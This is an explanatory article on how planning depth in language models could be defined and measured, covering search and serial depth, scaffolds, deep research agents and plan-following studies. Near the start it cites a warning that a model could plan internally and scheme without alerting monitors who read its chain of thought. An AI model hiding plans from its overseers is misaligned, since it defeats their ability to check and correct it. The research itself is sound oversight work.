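# Planning depth in language models: what it means and how it could be measured

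## What planning depth could mean

Planning depth is how far ahead a system works things out before it acts. The idea comes from game-playing programs and the psychology of decision-making, and researchers now apply it to large language models. A language model can plan by writing out steps and then following them. Software around the model can also do much of the planning, by giving the model one subtask at a time. Or the model can compute ahead internally before it writes anything, which is much harder to observe. Whether researchers can measure internal planning separately from the other two kinds depends on what "depth" means, and they use the word for at least three quantities.

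Planning depth matters for capability because reliably solving problems over many steps may require planning, not just producing one plausible word after another, as Nainani, Watts and colleagues argue in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). It also matters for oversight. People who check a model by reading its written reasoning will miss any plan it doesn't write down, and Hanna and Ameisen warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a model could use such plans to scheme without alerting its monitors.

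### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that Xu, Yu and colleagues studied in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), has 64 layers, so a text of 100 tokens gives 6,400 hidden states. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a prediction for the next token. The system uses that prediction to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

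Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can't move back down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that a late layer can influence an early one only through a written token. A result that emerges at layer 60 can influence layer 5 only if it affects which token the model writes and then reads back in. This is a large part of why models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written as tokens before the answer, whether or not the user sees it.

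A scaffold is the software around a model: prompts, loops, tools, memory, calls to other models, and programs that check the output. Usage varies, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) also counts chain-of-thought prompting as an external scaffold. It helps to distinguish chain of thought from scaffolding, because the model generates the text of a chain of thought, while a programmer writes the scaffold's loop.

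### Planning in classical AI

The branch of AI that studied planning long before language models existed has an exact definition of a planning problem. LaValle (2020), in *Problem Formulation*, gives it five parts:

- a set of states, one for each distinct situation the world could be in;
- for each state x, the actions available there;
- a transition function f, which gives the new state x′ = f(x, u) that results from taking action u in state x;
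- an initial state;
- a set of goal states.

A planner's task is to find a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. In their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) write that this involves a model that predicts what may happen if one takes certain actions, and a search over the alternatives. An action belongs to a plan when the planner picks it for what it makes possible later. A system with a good response ready for every situation can reach its goals without predicting anything, and Ghallab and colleagues treat such reactive behavior separately from planning.

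Writing fits this description fairly well. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition function appends that token to the text. The goal states are finished texts that meet the requirements, such as a couplet that rhymes or a program that passes its tests. Whether a model actually writes this way is an empirical question.

The number of action sequences to search grows exponentially with depth. The possible sequences form a tree, with the current state at the root and a branch from each state for every available action. With three actions per state, there are 3 states one step ahead, 9 at two steps, 27 at three, 81 at four and 243 at five. In general, b actions per state (the branching factor) and d steps (the depth) give bᵈ sequences, so ten actions per state give 10,000 sequences at four steps. A typical chess position has a little over thirty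 legal moves. Even at thirty, looking five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means comparing 24.3 million sequences. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step. Nobody searches trees this large in full, so people and programs prune them by following a few promising branches and dropping the rest.

A search therefore has a breadth as well as a depth. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines breadth as the number of candidate first moves a player considers, and depth as the largest number of plies the player looks ahead, where a ply is a single move by one side. In one of the paper's small example trees, the player considers two first moves and anticipates two possible replies by the opponent to one of them and none to the other. That tree has a breadth of two and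 a depth of two, although one of its branches stops after a single ply.

Searching one ply deeper can change which first move a player chooses. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5 points to the player, and move B leads to one that looks worth 3. A player who stops there chooses A. But after A, the opponent can move to a position worth either 6 or −10 to the player, and after B, to one worth either 4 or 2. A competent opponent will choose −10 after A and 2 after B, so B is the better move. This is the minimax rule, which carries values from the leaves of the tree back to the root, taking the maximum over the player's own moves and the minimum over the opponent's.

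### Three quantities that share a name

The planning horizon is how far ahead the anticipated content lies, in tokens or in steps. Xu and colleagues apply the term to hidden states and ask how much of the coming reasoning, or of the final answer, one can read from the hidden state at a given token. Ghallab and colleagues use the textbook sense, in which the horizon is the point where a planner stops looking ahead, takes an action or two, observes the result and plans again. A long horizon is weak evidence of search in a language model, because a textbook planner with a horizon of five has simulated five steps, while a language model whose hidden state carries information about the word five places ahead may have simulated nothing in between.

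Search depth is the number of dependent future steps that a system works out before it chooses the first one. Steps are dependent when the system has to evaluate each one in the situation that the previous one would create, so someone who only knows that an essay will have a beginning, a middle and an end hasn't searched three steps deep. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make a related distinction between a model that is forward-looking and one that is "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several possible continuations open before it commits to one. A model could look many steps ahead along a single path, or consider many alternatives for just the next word.

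Problems also have a search depth, the smallest number of steps one must look ahead to solve them, which can be mistaken for a property of the solver. In an experiment from *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required a planning depth of one to eight. The researchers compared each person's first attempt with the choices of eight simulated planners, one for each depth. At every level, the planner that best matched people's behavior had exactly the depth the puzzle required. An average of the measured depths would therefore mostly reflect which puzzles were used.

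Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It applies to any computation, whether or not it concerns the future. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the idea from complexity theory, where it corresponds to the time a calculation would need with unlimited processors. Adding processors speeds up only work that can run in parallel. Transformers do a great deal of work in parallel, but the longest chain that fits between one written token and the next grows only in proportion to the number of layers, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

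Searching further ahead requires more serial steps. Simulating a fifth move requires the position after the fourth, so simulating five moves in sequence takes a chain of at least five operations. Searching more branches need not lengthen the chain, because separate branches can run in parallel. Many long serial calculations involve no search, so serial depth doesn't imply search.

### Trying the distinction on cases

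Suppose a poet has written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and needs a second line that rhymes. The poet could write word by word and look for a rhyme on reaching the end, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation, or choose "rabbit" at the start and write toward it. Both approaches can produce the same line, so the finished poem doesn't show which one the poet used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku took the second approach, though the researchers had expected improvisation. The model represented candidate rhyme words internally before it began its second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

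The planning horizon in that example is seven words. The model seems to do little search. It has a couple of candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and favors one, with no sign that it explores a sequence of choices in which each leads to a new situation. This still counts as planning in the classical sense, because the model picks "starving" to lead up to "rabbit".

To be sure of a forced mate in chess, the attacker needs an answer to every defense. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. This is a mate in two, which takes three plies. (Jenner and colleagues write "move" where others write "ply", so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.) A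 mate in three takes five plies, three by the attacker and two by the defender. If Black has three legal replies each time, the attacker has to check nine lines and picture 25 positions. The horizon and the search depth are both five plies, and so is the chain of positions, each of which follows from the last.

A player could also find the same first move without searching at all. Jenner and colleagues contrast look-ahead with heuristics that use only the current position, such as playing a knight fork because of how the pieces are arranged. A strong player who has seen the pattern many times may sacrifice the knight without looking ahead. So a correct solution to a deep problem doesn't prove that the player searched deeply, especially if the player is a language model that may have seen the problem in training.

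Someone who adds ten numbers in their head with a running total makes nine additions. Each needs the total so far, so the procedure has a serial depth of nine. If helpers added pairs of numbers at the same time, they would have five numbers left after the first round, then three, then two, then one, for a total of four rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a sum of n numbers in this way, as a tree of depth log₂ n, and they define the depth of a function by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. By that measure, adding ten numbers has a depth of four, even for the person who took nine steps. Models also find shortcuts of this kind. According to Anthropic, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the size of the answer while a parallel path works out the last digit.

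Adding up a list of numbers doesn't require planning, however long the list, because there are no alternatives to compare and no need to take one step to make a better one possible. Someone who pairs a 7 with a 3 to make ten is planning a little, but the sum can be done without it. A model that gives the right total without any written working has shown that it can calculate internally. Deep internal search depends on that ability, but the right total is not evidence that any search took place.

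Hanna and Ameisen raise the hard case of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model only has to add two to the last number each time, and it doesn't write 8 in order to arrive at 14. But its future outputs are entirely predictable. Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a piece of information from a model's hidden states. At "6", a probe could probably tell that "14" is coming four numbers later, so if predictability counted as planning, the model would have a planning horizon of four steps. The hidden state may not even contain 14, since the probe could have learned to count in twos by itself. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object more generally that a probe's accuracy mixes what the model represents with what the probe can work out.

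One way to tell the counting model from the poet is to rule out the later item and see whether the earlier ones change. A poet who was writing toward "rabbit" will probably drop "starving" as well if "rabbit" is ruled out, whereas the counting model will still write 8, 10 and 12 if 14 is ruled out. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning relies on this difference, since it requires an internal representation that causes the later word and also shapes the text leading up to it.

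## Written plans, task decomposition and deep research workflows

An explicit plan exists as text or data outside the model's internal states, such as a numbered list in a chain of thought or a to-do file that the scaffold keeps. Most of the planning that people see models do is in text, though a model can also plan a rhyme within its hidden states. The model, a programmer or the user can write an explicit plan. While the plan is in the model's context (the text it reads before producing each new token), it can affect everything the model writes next. If the plan is in a file, anyone who can open the file can also check or change the plan.

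Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks. A person can do this in advance, a scaffold can do it by a fixed rule, or the model can do it in writing. If a programmer writes the split into the code, it stays the same for the whole run, but a model that lists the subtasks in its chain of thought can revise them after any step. Decomposition doesn't always involve planning in the classical sense. An editor who sends the twelve chapters of a book to twelve translators has split the task without working out what any step would lead to.

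In a deep research workflow, a system repeatedly searches, reads and revises its questions, then writes a report. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. These systems usually contain both an explicit plan and a decomposition of the task. The model drafts the plan and can revise it during the run, and the scaffold often stores it. In some products, the user can also revise the plan during the run.

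### From planning prompts to trained agents

In 2023, researchers could often get a model to write a plan just by asking for one. Plan-and-solve prompting, introduced that year, adds an instruction to the question telling the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. Asked what it would cost to carpet three rooms, the model might write that it will find each room's area, add the areas and multiply by the price, and then do so in the same response. The plan is only text in the context, so the model can depart from it.

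Least-to-most prompting spreads the work over several calls to the model. The first prompt asks only for a list of simpler questions that lead up to the original one. The scaffolding software then asks the model the easiest question, adds the answer to the prompt, asks the next question, and continues until it reaches the original. The model chooses the questions, but the software enforces their order, so a surprising answer can't change the list unless the programmer has allowed for it.

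Tree of Thoughts, also from 2023, has the model write several candidate next steps and rate them, while a search algorithm selects which ones to extend. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied search to agents that carry out tasks on realistic copies of websites. The software keeps a list of pages it could continue from. It takes the most promising one and has a model score, from 0 to 1, how likely that page is to lead to success. It then has a model suggest a next action 20 times, tries the five most frequent suggestions and adds the resulting pages to the list. If a branch turns out badly, the software goes back to a better page. It stops when a page scores high enough or after examining 20 pages.

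Koh and colleagues set both the maximum depth and the number of branches to five. A full tree of that size has 3,125 action sequences, so the search covers only a small part of it. The depth limit is a number in a settings file, so lowering it to three would make the system search less deeply without changing the model.

In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model writes a little reasoning and names an action, the software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. ReAct does not use a tree, and the model does not need to plan beyond the next action.

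Current agents still run this loop, but developers no longer rely on a special prompt to make them plan. OpenAI trained the model behind its research agent on difficult browsing tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model learned this way to plan a sequence of steps and to backtrack when necessary. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* likewise credits multi-step reinforcement learning for its agent's ability to search. Developers often also give coding agents a plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scaffolds SWE-agent, Trae agent and OpenHands all instruct the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch.

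Other scaffolds turn the plan into a program. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, built four kinds modeled on earlier systems. A predefined executor follows a complete plan without changing it. A sequential executor carries out a step, looks at the result and revises the remaining steps. A hierarchical executor has a coordinating model that assigns subgoals to workers. A search executor runs several candidate plans from start to finish and has a judge pick the best attempt, so it compares finished attempts rather than predicted outcomes.

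### How a deep research system works

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes two steps that ChatGPT takes before its research model starts. An intermediate model asks the user follow-up questions, and an intermediate model then rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt. Developers who call the research model directly don't get these steps, and the model starts researching whatever they send it. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a "collaborative planning" option, in which the agent returns a proposed plan that the user can review and refine before any research happens.

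Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the next stages. A lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the scaffold truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates subagents, which are model instances with their own contexts, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and task boundaries. In early versions the instructions were vaguer, and when the topic was the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

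Each subagent searches, reads and adjusts its next query to what it has found. A search returns only titles, URLs and short extracts, so the subagent has to fetch a page to read it in full. The subagents report back to the lead agent, which decides whether it has enough information. If it doesn't, it can change its strategy or create more subagents. Once the lead agent has finished, a separate agent matches the report's claims to sources.

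Only some deep research agents keep a separate plan. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) models the agent with a research state that holds the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes. At each step the agent picks one of five actions: plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which the agent can only search, fetch a page or stop. This agent has a history of what it did but no slot for a plan. It may still write a plan in its reasoning, or plan without writing anything, and you couldn't tell which from a log of its searches.

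Developers also differ in how much of the research process they let the model control. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, always plans the research, plans its actions, runs a loop of searching and gap-filling, and writes the report. The model supplies the content of these stages but can't rearrange them. Anthropic's lead agent has more freedom, although its prompt contains rules about effort: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Anthropic added these rules because agents were bad at judging how much effort a task needed. Some early agents created 50 subagents for a simple query.

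### One request, handled four ways

A request in OpenAI's announcement shows the differences. A user wants to know which countries to target with a translation app for iPhones. The user asks for a table covering the ten largest developed and ten largest developing economies, with the market shares of iOS and Android, the percentage of people who want to learn another language, and the change in mobile penetration over ten years. The user also wants recommendations that focus on markets where ChatGPT is active.

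GPT-4o, which doesn't write a chain of thought first, answered directly. It listed twenty countries but gave country-level figures only for the United States, produced no table, and recommended China, where ChatGPT isn't officially available.

A model with a chain of thought but no tools could reason better. It might write a plan to choose the countries, recall the four figures for each, rule out markets without ChatGPT and rank the rest. It might then notice that this rules out China. But it would still have to take every figure from memory.

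In a fixed pipeline, a programmer would write the steps in advance. The software would prompt the model for twenty countries, run one search for each country and statistic, use the model to extract a figure from the results, fill in the table and prompt the model for a recommendation. If a search found no survey of language learning in Italy, that cell would stay empty unless the programmer had foreseen the problem.

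OpenAI's deep research agent filled in the whole table. It had no national figures for interest in languages in Germany, France and Italy, so it used the same Europe-wide survey result for all three. This substitution is questionable as research, since people who think everyone should speak a foreign language don't necessarily want to learn one, but the agent decided on it during the run, in response to what it had found. It marked several other numbers as estimates, noted that ChatGPT was restricted in China, and recommended Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

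| Decision | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Fixed pipeline | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries to include | Model | Model | Model, when the software asks | Model |
| Order of the work | No separate steps | Model, in writing | Software | Model |
| What to search for | No searches | No searches | Software sets the topics, model may word the query | Model |
| Whether to change the plan | No written plan | Model | Nobody during the run | Model, sometimes the user |
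| When to stop | Model | Model | Software | Model, up to a limit in the software |
| Which tools are available | Software | Software | Software | Software |

### Why counting steps doesn't measure search depth

The table the user wanted has 80 cells, four for each of twenty countries. If an agent treated each cell as a subtask, its log would show at least 80 steps. But the agent doesn't need Brazil's figures to look up Japan's. The longest chain of dependent steps is about three: choose the countries, find their figures, and make a recommendation. Anthropic gives a similar example of work that is broad rather than deep, in which its system identified the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among subagents.

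An agent can take a long chain of dependent steps without looking ahead. OpenAI published part of a trace in which its agent looks for a particular 2012 article in the journal *Scientific Reports*. The extract shows 19 searches and page visits. The agent tries one query, finds a relevant category, runs into a page that won't load, looks for a cached copy, and later broadens its search. Most of these steps respond to something the agent couldn't have known at the start, so a purely reactive agent could produce the same trace.

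The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the work and on limits that the developer sets. Anthropic's rules about effort would change the count for the same model and question, and so would the cap on tool calls that OpenAI lets developers set. Counting tokens has the same problem, because some models write more than others. Anthropic did find that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. But token use measures how much work the system did, and most of that work could have been many shallow attempts.

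*Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mistake. The researchers had three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, play this traditional Vietnamese board game. They measured planning depth as the number of steps a model generated per move. The largest model exceeded 250 steps on some moves, the middle one reached about 150, and the smallest mostly stayed below 100. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that larger models plan more deeply.

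They never define a step, but it can't mean one move of lookahead. The games lasted up to 25 rounds, so if each player moves once per round, a whole game has at most 50 moves, far fewer than a depth of 250. The results also don't suggest a large difference in foresight between the two bigger models. Against the 70-billion-parameter model, the 8-billion-parameter model won 38% of games, drew 22% and lost 40%.

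The step counts fell as the games went on. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that later positions may be harder to reason about over many steps, but the counts may also have fallen because captures leave fewer pieces to describe. They also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classify the players' explanations. It labeled 65% of the largest model's explanations as long-term strategy, compared with 23% of the smallest model's. But the prompt assigned each player a persona, such as aggressive or defensive, and asked which move fitted its strategy. A model can describe a strategy in response without working out any of the opponent's replies.

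Step counts can also underestimate search depth. A player who thinks five plies ahead may write down only the chosen move. To measure search depth from text, researchers must find out which future positions the player considered and whether those positions affected the choice.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

A ten-step plan refers to ten future actions, but counting the steps is informative about planning depth only if the plan guides what the agent does, and often it doesn't.

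Oota and colleagues tested this with three open models (Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a simulated home, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing real software bugs. The model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan, and then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based program then compared the plan with the log. It counted a plan as followed if the model carried out every checkable step in the right order, even with extra actions in between.

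The models followed 22–27% of their plans on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web and 12–25% on SWE-bench, but 42–68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight to ten.

Some of this decline comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If an agent had an 85% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would complete 44% of five-step plans but only 20% of ten-step plans. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper than that, so the agents seem to have become less likely to carry out each step as plans got longer, although longer plans may also have come from harder tasks.

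The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person, and only 0.35 between the two people. It's evidently hard to tell whether an agent has followed a detailed plan, even with the plan and the log side by side.

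People also disagree about what should count as following a plan. An agent that finds the kitchen drawer empty ought to look elsewhere, even if that departs from its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having an AI judge assess the original plan and any revised plan separately. The judge must still mark an omitted step as a failure, even if the omission didn't make the final answer worse. This rule is reasonable for testing whether the written plan predicts behavior, but it penalizes some good decisions.

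Liu and colleagues studied a coarser plan, supplied by the developers rather than the model. They analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: finding the code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the patch. Other runs had no plan, a plan with a phase missing or added, a plan in a different order, or a reminder of the plan every five steps. Actions were easy to classify into such broad phases, and agreement between two people and the software was 0.99.

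The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and how closely the agent keeps to the planned phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits completes two of the four planned phases, in order, and adds no unplanned ones. Its fractions are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it scores about 0.63.

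Compliance varied a good deal between models. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs. The compliance score correlated only weakly with the size and complexity of a run (at most 0.2). Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more in the runs where they fixed the bug, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant for the other two models.

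The runs without a plan are the most informative because they show what the plan contributed, which compliance alone can't show. They use the same kind of test as ruling out "rabbit" to see whether "starving" disappears too. Devstral-small mostly went through the same four phases without any instructions, presumably because it had learned them in training, so its high compliance is little evidence that it was using the plan. DeepSeek-R1 complied least when given the plan, yet it fixed substantially fewer bugs without it, so the text must have affected its work even though it didn't follow the steps.

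Deviating from the plan isn't always a fault, either. Without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Chance accounts for many of these, but Liu and colleagues found a pattern in the ones that held up over repeated runs. The plan called for a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and spent the run trying to pass it. With no plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

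How well a plan is written is only weakly related to whether the agent succeeds. Oota and colleagues had a model grade ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success stayed between −0.19 and 0.19. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in the ordinary loop, where it completed 48% of the tasks. The search executor's plans averaged only 2.53, but it completed 91%. When the models chose which type of plan to use, their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

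Software can make an agent follow its plan in order. Oota and colleagues built predefined, sequential and hierarchical executors in which the program gives the model one step or subgoal at a time, so they didn't need to check whether the agent followed the order. On ALFWorld, the hierarchical executor still completed only about 79–85% of the planned steps before its budget ran out. A twelve-step run with such an executor shows that the program tracked twelve steps, but the model may have considered only one at a time.

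## The same model with different scaffolds

To find out how much of an agent's performance comes from its software, researchers can run one model on the same tasks with two or more scaffolds and compare the scores. They can also keep the scaffold and change the model. If the score changes with the scaffold, it doesn't depend on the model alone. Subtracting one score from the other to isolate the model's own ability to plan works only if a scaffold helps every model equally.

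### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models attempt the same set of tasks with two scaffolds. The thin scaffold runs the model in a loop with a few tools, and the thick one adds a planner, a memory and a checker. Model A completes 30% of the tasks with the thin scaffold and 60% with the thick one, while model B completes 50% and 62%.

| | Thin scaffold | Thick scaffold | Gain from the thick scaffold |
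|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model B | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| B's lead | 20 points | 2 points | |

The thick scaffold raises model A's score by 30 points but model B's by only 12. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model.

When a scaffold's effect depends on the model, there is more than one way to divide the credit for an improvement. Suppose a company moves from model A in the thin scaffold to model B in the thick one and gains 32 points. If it replaced the scaffold first, it gained 30 points from the scaffold and 2 from the model. If it replaced the model first, it gained 20 points from the model and 12 from the scaffold. The scaffold therefore accounts for 94% or 38% of the improvement, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives the scaffold 21 points, but that is a convention, and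 neither model gained 21 points from the thick scaffold.

The four scores also don't show why B gains less. B may already write good plans without a planner to prompt it, or it may do more of its planning internally. Or perhaps a third of the tasks need a website that no agent can open, which would keep both models below 67% however well they planned. Comparing scaffolds can show how much a score depends on the scaffold for a particular model and set of tasks, but not what the model computes before it writes.

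### How much scaffolds matter in practice

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan, then a fresh copy of the model carried it out. The third, planner-actor-rater, split the work among three roles.

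On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. These scores exclude runs that ended in an Anthropic API error, and counting those runs as wrong shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. The ReAct agent also had somewhat different tools, so the loop may not explain the whole gap. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, which makes them easier to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions with planner-then-executor and 75% with planner-actor-rater. But Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 23% of the easier questions with planner-then-executor, clearly fewer than with either of the other scaffolds. Writing the whole plan first evidently suits some models and not others.

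The scaffold also changed how many tool calls the agents made. On the harder questions, the same models averaged 22 with ReAct and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. This is another reason not to infer planning depth from the length of a log.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus was at least as sensitive as the smaller Claude models on the harder questions. Results from SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, suggest that stronger models do depend less on their scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores, which ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o depending on the scaffold, and from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. It may have narrowed partly because few solvable bugs were left. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with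 a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

Some comparisons are too small to show much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching from a tool-calling scaffold to ReAct lowered GPT-4o's score on simulated customer-service tasks by 27 points. That is a difference of four tasks out of 15, and rerunning an unchanged agent could move its score by 13 points.

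Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far such interactions undermine rankings of models. They used a statistical model that splits the variation in agents' results into parts. Let M be the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and e the remaining noise. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

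M / (M + T/t + S/s + e/(ts)).

A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. If a scaffold helps every model equally, its effect doesn't appear in the formula, because it doesn't change their order. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and e/(ts) but doesn't change S/s. If S is as large as M and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks are added.

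Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated that rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but an agent leaderboard is clearly much better evidence about systems than about models.

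Some of a model's habits persist when the scaffold changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% of its time testing, building and checking code, while Inkling spent 42–51% reading and searching. These differences could come from training habits as easily as from differences in how far ahead the models plan.

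### Agent time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of the tasks they can do, mostly in software and research. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) used an enlarged set of tasks to estimate that the time horizon of frontier models has doubled about every 196 days.

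An agent can have a long time horizon without planning far ahead, because a task that takes a person four hours may consist of many short pieces, each of which the agent can start without thinking about the next. Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. METR also notes that its test tasks include relatively few that the latest models can't do.

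METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back, as many people suspected, by comparing them with the AI companies' own products. It ran Opus 4.5 in METR's ReAct scaffold and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate them. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans toward Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

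The ranges are so wide that the test could have missed a moderate difference. It also compared only well-developed scaffolds, so it doesn't contradict the large gaps Starace found. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best scaffold may depend on the model.

A written plan can hinder a model. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach.

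### Planning and execution

An agent can fail a long task because it planned badly or because it made a mistake while carrying out a good plan, and the final score doesn't show which. Researchers can separate the two causes by supplying the plan and testing only the execution.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, a model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

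Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes was below 50%. Some decline is inevitable because small error rates compound, as they do in long written plans. If errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. So a small improvement in accuracy can make an agent look far more capable of long tasks even if it plans no differently.

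But the errors weren't independent. Sinha and colleagues changed how many wrong answers appeared in the record of earlier turns, and models without written reasoning made more new mistakes when there were more old ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing didn't show this effect. Written reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task required no search, so these figures don't measure search depth.

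### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

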